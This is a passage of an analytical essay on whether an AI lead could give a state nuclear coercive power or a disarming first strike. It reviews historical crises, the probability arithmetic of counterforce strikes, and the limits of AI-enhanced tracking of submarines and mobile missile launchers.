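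Sechser and Fuhrmann concede that nuclear compellence succeeded in Cuba, but they don't think the American victory was clear-cut. Downes and Glaser say both the United States and the Soviet Union achieved some success. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. Such a bargain is hard to record in a dataset that allows only two outcomes for each side, achieving its goals or not.

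Even the label "challenger" is open to argument. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of scholarly reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Beardsley used Cuba to question whether some of the book's findings depend on arbitrary coding. The Soviet Union changed the status quo by sending the missiles, and the United States then demanded another change by insisting on their removal. If the United States was the challenger, Cuba is a rare success for nuclear compellence. If the Soviet Union was, Cuba is a failed challenge to a stronger opponent and is weaker evidence on whether nuclear weapons can extract concessions.

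Downes and Glaser think the nuclear balance did affect Khrushchev. He had given little weight to a nuclear confrontation because he expected to install the missiles undetected. Once American aircraft found them, he was in the crisis he had hoped to avoid. On their account, superiority mattered, but its effect depended on Khrushchev's mistaken belief that the missiles would stay hidden until they were installed.

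The United States also had stronger conventional forces in the Caribbean and arguably cared more than Moscow about missiles so close to its coast. Either advantage could explain much of the result, and a single case is not enough to separate their effects from that of the warhead count. The eight-to-one warhead ratio also falls in the range where Fanlo and Sukin find no general benefit from superiority, so Cuba may be an exception.

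McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, who advised Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis, warned in 1982 with George Kennan and Gerard Smith that any use of nuclear weapons carried a high risk of a general war that would ruin everyone. The warning suggests that Bundy and McNamara did not think a larger arsenal could win a nuclear war. But the Soviet arsenal had caught up by then, so the warning is only weak evidence of what they believed in 1962.

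### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years, no state could have responded to an American nuclear attack with nuclear weapons of its own. The United States used its first bombs in August 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. This period is the closest historical parallel to the position of an AI leader that was safe from nuclear retaliation.

The American nuclear monopoly began with what may be the clearest success of nuclear compellence. After the attack on Hiroshima, Truman warned that more atomic bombs would follow unless Japan surrendered. Japan had not known the United States had such a weapon, so this is the purest example of surprise in Downes and Glaser's list. They caution against crediting the surrender to the threat alone. Japan was already losing badly, and the Soviet Union declared war on it two days after Hiroshima. The United States had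 also shown it would carry out the threat, because it had already destroyed a city with an atomic bomb, which no later coercer has done.

The monopoly achieved much less against the Soviet Union. Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and Soviet scientists went on building a bomb. In June 1948, Stalin blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain, the same type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. But it overcame the blockade by flying in food and coal until Stalin lifted it in May 1949.

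These years still don't show that nuclear threats against Moscow would have failed, because Washington hardly made any. Downes and Glaser list no nuclear compellent threats between Japan's surrender and the Soviet threat at Suez in 1956. They class the American signals over Berlin as deterrence. The bombers may have discouraged Stalin from shooting down the transport planes, or he may never have intended to.

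The restraint had practical causes. The United States had only a few dozen bombs even in 1948, and it had sent most of its wartime army home. Even without nuclear weapons, Stalin could probably have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe with the Red Army. A friendly Eastern Europe also mattered more to the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded, than to the United States.

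An AI leader would have far more nuclear weapons than Truman did, and might have much better conventional forces too, so it could make threats that he could not. But the American nuclear monopoly suggests that a state safe from nuclear retaliation does not always get its way. The target may still be able to hurt the leader's allies, and the leader's government may not want to kill hundreds of thousands of people over a border or a weapons programme.

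### When one side cannot retaliate

Most of the data on nuclear superiority compare the stockpiles of states that could still do each other terrible harm. Downes and Glaser argue that extra warheads give no bargaining advantage once both sides have large second-strike forces, but that a threat is more credible when the state making it is less vulnerable. *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev's reply to Kroenig, also focuses on whether a state's weapons would survive an attack rather than on how many it has.

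The record is fairly discouraging for an AI leader that has better missiles but could still lose several cities. *Threading the Needle* (2025) likewise gives nuclear superiority only a limited role in crisis bargaining. It finds more leverage in limited conventional operations that stay below the rival's threshold for nuclear use, but predicts that opportunities for these will be rare.

The failure of states with arsenals fifty times larger than their opponents' is weak evidence about how an AI leader would fare if it could block retaliation altogether. Beardsley and Asal's results for crises with non-nuclear states are closer to that situation and suggest some advantage. Sechser and Fuhrmann's results suggest none, but few of the threats they counted were nuclear, and few concerned anything the coercer cared about deeply.

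The Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969 may be the closest case between two nuclear-armed states. China had tested its first bomb only five years earlier, and the Soviet Union had a far larger arsenal. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear facilities, but China did not give way. In August, Soviet officials began asking other governments how they would react to a Soviet strike on those facilities, and China then returned to talks about the border. Sechser and Fuhrmann call this victory "feeble". The Soviet Union had asked only for negotiations, so the case does not show whether the same threat could have won territory or made China give up its bomb.

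If AI let a state find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, Downes and Glaser's argument about surprise would favour the leader at first. The rival would have entered the dispute believing that its deterrent was safe, as Japan entered its war without knowing about the atomic bomb. But to make its threat believable, the leader would have to prove that it had this new ability. Truman could prove he had the bomb by destroying a city, and then threaten to use it again. If an AI leader showed how it was tracking a rival's submarines, the rival would learn what to fix.

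## What a disarming first strike must achieve at once

An AI leader that could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fired them would have no need to win a contest of resolve. The attack would have to succeed almost completely, at the first attempt and within minutes. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, lists six requirements that the attacker must meet at the same time:

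1. Prevent the rival from launching on warning.
2. Find and destroy its missile submarines.
3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy all its silos.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, the moral aversion to using nuclear weapons.

Bombers have no entry of their own, but the attacker must also destroy them before they take off.

The first four requirements are harder to meet together than separately. If the attacker sinks a submarine an hour early, the rival may put its missile trucks on the road. If it hits the silos first, the submarine captains may receive orders to fire. Missile defence makes the other tasks easier, because an attacker that can shoot down five missiles can let five survive the strike. The taboo affects whether leaders would order the strike. Fallout from even a perfect strike with Cold War weapons could have killed tens of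 millions of people in the target country.

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been infeasible because of its expense, not because of physics, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90% by the mid-2030s. The attacker could then buy far more sensors, missiles and interceptors, but they would still have to work together during the strike.

### The odds of destroying everything

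Suppose a rival has 400 separate targets and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If each strike succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of destroying all 400 is 0.99^400, or about 2 percent. On average, four targets survive.

| Chance of destroying each target | Average number surviving, out of 400 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | About 1 in 800 million |
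| 99% | 4 | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.987% | 0.05 | 95% |

An attacker can improve these odds by firing twice at each target. If each shot independently has a 99 percent chance of success, a target has a 1-in-10,000 chance of surviving both, and the chance of destroying all 400 rises from 2 percent to 96 percent. That might work against silos, which can't move, but a second torpedo doesn't help against a submarine if both are fired at the same wrong location.

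Real failures are often linked, which greatly changes the odds of destroying every target. Suppose the whole attack depends on one piece of software that works 99 percent of the time, destroying all 400 targets if it works and none if it fails. Each target still has a 99 percent chance of destruction, and four still survive on average. But there is now a 99 percent chance that none survives and a 1 percent chance that all do.

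A real attack would fall between these cases. A new way of tracking one submarine would probably reveal others of the same class, so a single breakthrough could remove much of a fleet. If the attacker is wrong about how deep those submarines sail, all of them could survive, and a leak an hour before the attack could save weapons of every kind. The multiplication therefore means that the attacker needs either extraordinary reliability or great confidence that its plan has no shared flaw, but it does not prove that a disarming strike is impossible.

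### What the prize would have to be worth

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple rule for when a first strike pays. Let p be the chance of complete success, V the value of the prize, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of striking. The attacker's expected payoff is pV − (1 − p)D − I. If waiting is worth zero, striking pays only if

V > (I + (1 − p)D) / p

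Keep D at 1,000, as in the brinkmanship example, and let I be 10.

| Chance of complete success | The prize must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| 99% | 20 |
| 95% | 63 |
| 90% | 122 |
| 50% | 1,020 |
| 10% | 9,100 |
| 2% | 49,500 |

The threshold rises quickly as p falls because retaliation becomes more likely and the prize less likely. The coercer in the earlier example, which valued a change of government at 10, should not strike even with a 99 percent chance of success. If I is zero, the rule reduces to the simple brinkmanship formula, with 1 − p as the risk of disaster.

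Tan contrasts this rule with the race to build artificial general intelligence. In that race, a catastrophe would hit a state whether it deployed first or waited, so D cancels out and does not discourage anyone from racing. In a nuclear standoff, a state that waits avoids D.

But a government may also expect to lose something by waiting, perhaps because it thinks its rival is about to fire. It should subtract that expected loss, W, from the top of the fraction. With p at 90 percent and W at 100, the threshold falls from 122 to 11. James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks a first strike is more likely to come from this kind of mutual fear in a crisis than from a plan made in advance.

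The rule also treats all failures as equally disastrous, whether the attack leaves four weapons or 400, although a leader might see a very large difference between the two.

### Models of an attack on Russia

The best-known public estimate suggested that the United States had nearly reached the required odds twenty years ago. *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (Lieber and Press, 2006) used standard unclassified formulas to model a surprise American attack on Russia. The most accurate weapons were aimed at the hardest targets, and the fastest at the forces that could react most quickly. In the model, the attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held if American weapons were 20 percent less accurate than expected, if only 70 percent of them worked, or if Russian silos were 50 percent harder than expected.

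The modeled attack used 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, or three to four per target, according to the exchange of letters in *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). It also depended on the poor state of Russia's nuclear forces and radar at the time. Russian missile submarines had made about two patrols a year since 2000, down from 60 in 1990, and all nine were usually in port. The bombers were at two bases, the mobile missiles rarely left their garrisons, and Russian radar had a gap facing the Pacific. Lieber and Press wrote in the technical version, *The End of MAD?* (2006), that a strike on an alerted Russian force would probably fail.

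James Wirtz, one of the letter writers, objected that these assumptions decided the result. If Russia cannot launch before the warheads arrive and its submarines are in port, the attacker's success is largely assumed from the start. He has a point, because *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* varies accuracy, reliability and silo hardness in its three tests but keeps Russia's submarines in port in all of them.

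In *Open to question* (2006), Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, disputed Lieber and Press's description of those forces. They had said that failed tests were holding back Russia's new Topol-M missile, but only one of its 15 test flights had failed. About half of Russia's land-based missiles would probably soon be mobile, and Podvig thought these would have a good chance of surviving an attack if Russia operated them properly. In Flory, Payne and colleagues' *Nuclear Exchange* (2006), the Pentagon also complained that Lieber and Press had made many errors, and it denied seeking the ability to carry out a disarming first strike. Podvig thought Lieber and Press answered this denial well, since a force may be able to disarm a rival whether or not anyone designed it to.

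The model is now mainly useful as a warning about neglecting nuclear forces. Russia has missile submarines at sea again, so an attacker could no longer count on finding them all in port.

In the same letters, Wirtz and Tom Sauer, a political scientist, disagree about how much retaliation is needed to deter. Sauer thinks one accurate and invulnerable weapon would be enough. Wirtz thinks even a remote possibility of retaliation would stop almost any leader. He cites an estimate that 100 one-megaton warheads aimed at American cities could promptly kill 25 million to 66 million people.

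Lieber and Press reply that governments have often taken enormous risks. Germany lost more than 2 million people in the First World War, and Japan attacked a far larger economy in 1941. Through the 1950s, the United States planned to launch a massive nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent, although its leaders were never certain they would escape retaliation. They changed the plan only when they expected surviving Soviet weapons to destroy several American cities.

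The American case is better evidence because its leaders knew what nuclear weapons could do, whereas few leaders in 1914 expected losses on the scale that followed. But the American plan was for responding to an invasion that would have threatened vital interests, and an AI leader seeking to dictate terms would have less reason to accept the same risk.

### Models of an attack on China

For decades, China relied on a nuclear force that might not have survived a first strike. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Wu (2020) modelled a Soviet attack on China in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found that Chinese retaliation was far from assured in all three cases. In their 2006 article, Lieber and Press counted only 18 Chinese intercontinental missiles, all in fixed positions, unfuelled and with their warheads in storage. They thought an American strike could succeed even if China was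 on alert.

Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) calls the logic of this posture "first strike uncertainty". China does not have to guarantee retaliation, as long as the attacker cannot be confident of destroying all of China's nuclear weapons. Tan's rule shows why this might work. With D at 1,000, a 10 percent chance of failure raises the threshold to 122. Nobody attacked China in those years, but that may be because nobody wanted to, so the history is weaker support.

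China's recent build-up has helped its second strike less than the warhead count suggests. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington applied Wu's model to China's 2025 force and a projected 2035 force in *Is the Hunt Back On?*

| Part of the force | Result of an American first strike |
|---|---|
| Silos, 2025 | None expected to survive |
| Silos, 2035 | At most two or three missiles survive |
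| Mobile launchers in peacetime | Very few survive |
| Mobile launchers on high alert, 2030s | At most 22 survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The last figure assumes that American surveillance keeps improving, and the silo results assume that China does not launch before the warheads land. The model also relies on estimates of how likely American sensors are to find each launcher, which nobody outside the two governments can check. Even so, alert status matters more than the number of silos. Thirty 425-kiloton warheads could devastate American cities.

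Striking China's silos would still use up many of an attacker's warheads. CSIS assumes that the United States would hold back half its deployed warheads to deter Russia, which on current numbers leaves about 885. Aiming two at each of the 350 new silos that China is expected to have by the 2030s would use 700 of them. An AI leader could build more warheads, but its rivals would probably notice.

### Whether anyone could know the odds

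All these calculations depend on p, and Fearon doubts anyone could find its value without a rehearsal. He contrasts a first strike with a national air traffic system, which is also complex but runs every day, so its operators can learn from failures. Simulations would depend on assumptions that nobody could check, and even if AI improved the forecasts, leaders might be unable to tell.

Some steps are easier to test than he allows. An attacker could follow a submarine for months and check its predictions when the submarine returned to port. It could fire test missiles and rehearse cyberattacks on copies of enemy equipment. But it could not test whether everything would work together against an enemy trying to survive, which is where a shared flaw would be most likely to escape notice.

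Israel's 2025 campaign against Iran's missile launchers is a rough guide to what good preparation can achieve. Israel had spent years gathering intelligence and had smuggled drones into Iran. According to CSIS, Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of the force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. The campaign was a remarkable success by conventional standards, but Iran still fired 150 missiles in its first two waves, which would have been catastrophic if they had carried nuclear warheads.

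An attacker's inability to test a disarming strike limits confidence in the plan but does not make the strike fail. A plan might have a 95 percent chance of success without anyone knowing it. A cautious leader would hold back because of this uncertainty, while a reckless one might trust a simulation that was wrong.

Geist's objection is about sensor fusion, which means combining data from many sensors to work out where each object is. Suppose one satellite sees 20 identical trucks and another sees 20 an hour later. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match the first set to the second. Efficient methods exist for matching two sets, but no known method is fast in every case for three or more. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work needed to solve it grows so quickly with the problem's size that no computer could finish the large cases.

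In *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), Geist and Alvin Moon apply this kind of reasoning more broadly, looking for limits on AI in the laws of physics and the theory of computation. They call the paper a preliminary framework. Fearon describes Geist's own conclusion about first strikes differently in two footnotes. In one, Fearon writes that we can be certain AI will not solve the sensor fusion problem, and in the other, only that the problem may be intractable.

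The weaker version is easier to defend, because an intractability result usually shows that no fast method gives the right answer in every case, which doesn't mean that a particular case is hard. Trucks that are far apart, or that a satellite watches continuously, are easy to match. The attacker also may not need an exact answer, because it could fire at every likely position if its weapons were cheap enough. The result doesn't apply to a silo whose coordinates are already known.

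The results show that faster computers alone cannot guarantee success, and that a defender can make the problem harder by adding decoys. Missing information is a separate and perhaps stronger limit. If no sensor saw a truck turn into a forest, an AI can only guess where it went.

### Peacetime surprise and alerted forces

Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* argues that an attacker could largely avoid having to search for weapons by striking without warning in peacetime, when most of a country's nuclear weapons would be in known places.

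| | Surprise in peacetime | Rival on alert |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Many in port, a few at sea | More at sea |
| Mobile launchers | Mostly in garrisons | On roads or in shelters |
| Bombers | Parked at known bases | Ready to take off |
| Silos | Known positions | Same positions |
| Leaders | Not expecting an attack | Watching for one |

The two hard tasks that remain are finding a handful of submarines and hitting everything else before the rival can launch. Missile defence would have to stop any missiles launched by forces the strike missed. Pimpale describes the analysis as qualitative because much of the necessary information is secret, so it includes no estimate of p.

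The argument is a good reply to Geist because it shrinks the problem he considers intractable, but it is a weaker reply to Wirtz, who pointed out in 2007 that motive and opportunity rarely coincide. A state has little reason to gamble on a nuclear attack in quiet times. A crisis may give it a reason, but by then its rival will have sent submarines to sea and moved its missile trucks. Lieber and Press answered that Russia, which suffered a disastrous surprise attack in June 1941, would not leave its forces exposed in the first place. If so, the easiest targets would disappear before an attacker was ready.

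A large AI lead might put rivals on alert. Pimpale expects states that fear for their deterrents to enlarge their arsenals, shorten their decision times and rely more on launch on warning, even before the leader has finished building its new weapons. But high alert is expensive and increases the risk of accidents. Most countries keep only some of their missile submarines on patrol because of the cost, so a patient attacker could wait for a rival to lower its alert level.

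Keeping the capability secret would preserve surprise, but Pimpale notes that an AI leader would then gain from it only by carrying out the strike. An AI leader that wants to dictate terms has to reveal the capability, and so gives up some of the surprise that makes the attack most feasible.

Pimpale notes that alliances could also force an attacker to deal with several countries' arsenals at once. If two independent attacks each have a 90 percent chance of complete success, the chance that both succeed is only 81 percent. Wirtz warned that a strike on Russia would use up almost the whole American arsenal and leave the United States exposed to other nuclear powers. Lieber and Press replied that more than 350 deployed warheads would remain, with over 1,000 available within days.

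## Finding submarines and mobile launchers

When a rival is on alert, much of its retaliatory force is on submarines at sea or trucks on the road. A nearby nuclear explosion would destroy either one, so they survive only as long as the attacker doesn't know where to aim. AI could help find them because it is good at picking faint patterns out of masses of sensor data.

Seawater blocks almost every sensor, so a submarine can cross an ocean unnoticed. A missile truck is visible to any satellite overhead, so its crew has to rely on shelter, movement and the truck's resemblance to other trucks to avoid detection.

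### Why the sea hides a submarine

Navies hunt submarines mainly by sound. Seawater almost immediately absorbs the radio waves that radar uses to find aircraft, and even the colours of light that penetrate best fade within a few hundred metres. Only low-frequency sound travels far, as Winter-Levy explained to 80,000 Hours, and the ocean distorts it on the way.

Passive sonar picks up the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller without giving the listener away. It usually gives only a direction, so the listener must manoeuvre or combine several sensors to work out the distance. Modern submarines are also very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

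Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and detects the echo, so it works even against a silent submarine. But the echo has to make the return trip, so the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the searcher can hear the echo, which gives it time to leave. Multistatic sonar partly solves this by placing silent receivers far from the transmitter, so the submarine's crew can hear the transmitter but can't tell where the receivers are.

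The distance at which a submarine can be detected depends heavily on its speed and on the sensor. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, cites a Chinese naval study that estimated how far away American equipment could detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide near Okinawa. A string of microphones towed behind a ship would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 kilometres and a fast one at 3 to 49. A large array on the seabed would detect a slow submarine at 5 to 63 kilometres and a fast one at 50 to 90. The ranges for slow submarines are more relevant to missile submarines, which have little reason to move fast on patrol.

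### Magnetism, lasers and wakes

Submarines also disturb the sea and the Earth's magnetic field. The published figures in this table come from Stefanick and Pimpale.

| Method | What it detects | Reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-frequency active sonar | Echo from the hull | Roughly 50–100 km | Warns the target |
| Magnetic sensor | Distortion of the Earth's field by the hull | About 1 km; some claim 6 km for quantum sensors | Signal fades very fast with distance |
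| Electric-field sensor | Currents from different metals in the hull | Tens of metres | Useful in mines, not for searching |
| Laser ranging (lidar) from above | Light reflected by the hull | About 200 m deep; China is working on 500 m | Cloud and false contacts |
| Satellite radar | Traces of the wake on the surface | No proven reach against a slow, deep submarine | Depth, low speed and wind |

A submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor would have to be 216 times more sensitive to detect it at 6 kilometres than at 1. AI can help separate a weak signal from noise, but it can't change how quickly the signal weakens. Stefanick adds that decoys would easily fool such a sensitive detector.

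Detecting submarines with lidar from orbit would be technically demanding but plausible. A satellite moves at about 7 kilometres a second and might need to land three laser pulses on a hull 10 metres wide, so it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second. At 1 joule per pulse, that takes a 2-kilowatt laser. Cloud is a bigger obstacle, since it typically covers 50 to 80 percent of the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale points out that an attacker could wait for a clear day. However, the skies would have to be clear over every patrol area at once, and the submarines would have to be shallow enough for the laser to reach.

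Satellite radar works through cloud and at night. The usual type, synthetic aperture radar, combines echoes gathered along the satellite's path into a detailed image. It can't detect a deep submarine directly, but it might pick up the faint pattern that the submarine's wake leaves on the surface. In Chinese simulations, this worked in the right conditions, but the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or the wind was strong.

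The most exotic proposal is to detect neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and no shielding can stop. They pass through detectors almost as easily, which is why Japan's Super-Kamiokande detector needs 50,000 tons of water. Pimpale hopes quantum effects might make detectors much smaller, but nobody knows whether that is physically possible.

### How many sensors a search would need

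Stefanick works through an example in which ten attack submarines search for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea near Russia or China. Two attack submarines search each fifth of the area. Each one hears everything within 10 kilometres and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour.

If the missile submarines stay still, the search takes 63 days. If they move, they may enter water that the hunters have already checked, so it takes about 180 days to reach a 95 percent chance of finding any particular one. The chance of having found all five by then is only 77 percent. This estimate favours the hunters, because it assumes that they never have a false alarm, that nobody attacks them and that they know which fifth of the sea holds each submarine. The ten hunting submarines would also be a fifth of the 50 attack submarines that the US Navy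 had in 2022.

An attacker that wanted to watch the whole area at once would need a grid of sensors. If each one covers a circle of radius r, the smallest number that leaves no gaps in an area A is about

N = A / (2.6 r²)

| Range of each sensor | Sensors for 3 million km² (home waters) | Sensors for 30 million km² (open ocean) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 46,000 | 460,000 |
| 10 km | 11,500 | 115,000 |
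| 20 km | 2,900 | 29,000 |
| 50 km | 460 | 4,600 |

Doubling a sensor's range cuts the number of sensors needed by three-quarters. In deep open water, sound weakens roughly with the square of distance, so a sensor with twice the range must detect a signal a quarter as strong. If AI could pick out signals ten times fainter than today's systems, the number of sensors needed in home waters would drop from 11,500 to about 1,150.

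That would be a huge saving, but ocean conditions can cancel it. Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea can vary a hundredfold between winter and summer. Near Hainan Island, a small change of direction can make a sound 100 to 1,000 times weaker. A sensor network designed for average conditions would have gaps on many days, and the defender could also add noise.

Better acoustic detection helps less with underwater drones used to follow submarines. A drone that runs low on power has to call another to take over, so the drones can be no farther apart than they can signal without being detected. Stefanick assumes a generous signalling range of 10 kilometres. Covering 10 million square kilometres of ocean would then take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair.

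An AI leader might be able to afford a fleet of 100,000 drones to follow submarines. If each drone costs $10 million today, the fleet would cost $1 trillion, but it would cost $100 billion if AI cut manufacturing costs by 90 percent. Giving the drones enough endurance is harder. A Chinese naval academy calculated that an American drone with an improved power source could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour. At that speed it could follow a submarine for about 12 days, but the submarine stays out for months. Pimpale suggests using small nuclear reactors. Stefanick replies that a drone with a reactor would need so much quieting equipment that it would be about as large and expensive as an attack submarine.

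### From one detection to a strike

A single detection helps little unless the attacker can keep tracking the submarine or hit it quickly. Pimpale says a one-megaton nuclear depth charge would destroy a submarine within about 3.6 kilometres. If the submarine moves at 10 kilometres an hour in an unknown direction, the area the attacker has to bomb grows with the square of the time since detection.

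| Time since detection | Area where the submarine could be | Depth charges needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 35 km² | 1 |
| 1 hour | 314 km² | 8 |
| 6 hours | 11,300 km² | About 280 |
| 24 hours | 181,000 km² | About 4,400 |

When it launches a disarming strike, an attacker needs a recent position for every submarine and weapons close enough to arrive within minutes. An attacker whose network found each submarine once a day would learn a lot about patrol habits but could not carry out such a strike.

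Tracking means joining separate detections into a path, and false alarms can ruin it. Suppose a system checks each of the 11,500 sensors once a minute for the sound of a submarine. That makes about 17 million checks a day, so an error rate of one in a million would produce about 17 false alarms daily, and one in 10,000 would produce nearly 1,700. Operators can make the sensors less sensitive, but then they miss real submarines. The system can also add a false detection to a real submarine's track, which makes the track less accurate. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that, above a certain density of false alarms, a tracking system fails however much computing power it has.

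AI could probably help most by interpreting sensor data. A system that learned to tell submarines from whales, fishing boats and old wrecks would raise fewer false alarms without losing sensitivity. It could also combine raw data from many sensors before deciding whether anything was there, which would let it detect weaker signals. But the sensors would then have to send far more data through cables and radio links, which the defender could cut or jam. In 2021, someone cut the cables of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network.

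### When the US Navy followed Soviet submarines

The United States once tracked a large part of the Soviet missile submarine fleet, as Austin Long and Brendan Green (2015) describe in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*. Early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so submarines from the western Soviet Union had to sail between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to get within range of American cities. The US Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of seabed microphones. The network used the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean where sound carries for hundreds of miles because it bends back toward the middle of the layer whenever it strays up or down.

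SOSUS gave only a submarine's rough position. Aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed it down, and a quiet American submarine could sometimes follow its target for an entire patrol. These submarines followed so often and so closely that they collided with their targets at least three times in 1970 alone.

The Soviet Navy escaped some of this pressure in the 1970s, when longer-range missiles let its submarines stay in "bastions", home waters that its ships and aircraft could defend. These seas were too shallow for the deep sound channel. The Americans responded with longer towed arrays and with microphones they could lay quickly near the bastions. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could do "a body count and know exactly where they were".

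An admiral's recollection is weaker evidence than a test, and Long and Green take no position on whether a first strike would have worked. Still, their history gives reason to be cautious about expert opinion. The physicist Richard Garwin thought it inconceivable that anyone could secretly trail a whole fleet for long, but the navy was coming closer to doing so than outsiders knew. The best evidence about today's submarines is also secret, so public assessments could be wrong again.

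But the American advantage depended on noisy submarines and narrow routes to the open ocean. A retired naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the United States to be highly certain of finding them once a crisis began. Russian ones are probably quieter. An AI leader would therefore need a new advantage in finding submarines.

### Whether AI could make the ocean transparent

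Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond, partly because they are hard to track and partly because of geography. Russia and China keep their submarines near home, where they can run active sonar openly, connect seabed sensors by cable and protect both with aircraft, while hostile submarines have to search in silence. The United States relies instead on tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, where its submarines are very hard to find.

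Sensors near home protect missile submarines by detecting their hunters. In Stefanick's simple model, both sides search at random, and the chance that the hunter is found first is the defender's detection rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates. If the defender's sensors detect hunters four times as fast as hunters detect missile submarines, the hunter is found first 80 percent of the time. A missile submarine can also lead a suspected follower past friendly sensors, which Cold War analysts called delousing.

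Decoys slow the search further. A defender can record one of its own submarines and play the sound from a drone. In shallow water, the recording doesn't have to be very good, because the high frequencies that carry many identifying details fade as the sound travels. Russia has advertised a drone called Surrogat that can imitate a submarine and travel 1,400 kilometres, though outsiders can't tell how well it works.

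Much of this case depends on both sides improving at a similar pace, as Stefanick expects. A large AI lead would break that assumption, and Pimpale's opposing argument centres on this point. Pimpale estimates that an AI leader could build a useful surveillance network in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven.

The comparison is a little unfair to the defender, which can add decoys or change patrol routes much sooner than it can build a new submarine. Pimpale also concedes that no single detection method is decisive, that no country can find all of another's submarines today, and that mass production may be the step AI speeds up least. But the defender can't choose the right countermeasure if it doesn't know which sensor found its submarines. Pimpale suggests that a country leading in AI might hide part of its sensor network by building radar transmitters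 into new communications satellites such as Starlink's, which can already receive faint signals.

Others also doubt that submarines and mobile missiles can stay hidden. Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better acoustic sensors, data analysis and underwater drones favour the side searching for submarines, though Pimpale notes that they do not examine these technologies in depth. Rose Gottemoeller warns in *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) that new sensors and big-data analysis may expose both submarines and mobile missiles, leaving states unable to guarantee retaliation, but she does not support this with a search estimate comparable to Stefanick's.

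Chinese scientists helped make the phrase "transparent ocean" famous by using it for a planned satellite mission called Guanlan. The mission would use lidar to study the upper ocean, down to about the depth where the water rapidly turns colder. Stefanick thinks the scientists may have caused more alarm than they intended, because tracking a submarine requires a satellite to return every few minutes, which isn't necessary for measuring the sea's optical properties. He also cites Chinese work on parts of the tracking problem, such as reducing false alarms in multistatic sonar, detecting underwater drones and relaying data from floating microphones by aircraft. Much of this work would help China protect its own submarines, and he cautions against treating it as a statement of the navy's plans.

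In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine a more dramatic scenario, in which AI makes undersea sensing technology progress ten times as fast by 2030. By 2040, the world would have a century's worth of advances. When the last of the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines began its first patrol, sensing would already be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of the submarine's service life.

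This thought experiment shows how badly a forty-year submarine programme fits with fast research. It isn't a forecast, and it doesn't show that submarines would become visible. Ten times as much research could bring engineers to the limits of sonar sooner, but the signal would still fade with distance and the sea would still be noisy. The case that submarines will become easy to find would be much stronger if research turned up a new physical effect, but nobody can sensibly estimate how likely that is.

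The defender can use AI too, even if its AI is less advanced. It can plan patrols around known sensors and search its own waters for intruders. Robots can check hulls for tracking beacons before each patrol. A decoy drone can run on simple software because it has to sound convincing for only a few hours, while the drone hunting it has the harder task of telling it apart from a real submarine. These advantages would help Russia and China most. Britain always keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, but when there is only one, an attacker has a single target to follow.

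### Watching missile trucks from space

Mobile launchers are easier to see than submarines. A Russian SS-25 missile and its launcher together weigh more than 100 tons, so only some roads and bridges can carry them, and they travel with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards. Earlier satellites were poor at tracking launchers because each satellite passed over quickly, clouds blocked its cameras, and the launcher had moved by the time analysts found it in the pictures.

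Radar works through cloud, and better signal processing now lets even commercial radar satellites image moving trucks. Pimpale estimates that a radar satellite passes over a given region about every 30 minutes. The United States plans to launch satellites designed to track moving ground targets, starting in 2028. Pimpale thinks either the United States or China could have continuous coverage by about 2030.

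A launcher can get away during the gap between looks, called the revisit time. Suppose it drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and one warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. The delay in the table runs from the last sighting to the explosion, so it includes the missile's flight time.

| Delay | Farthest the launcher can get | Area | Warheads to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
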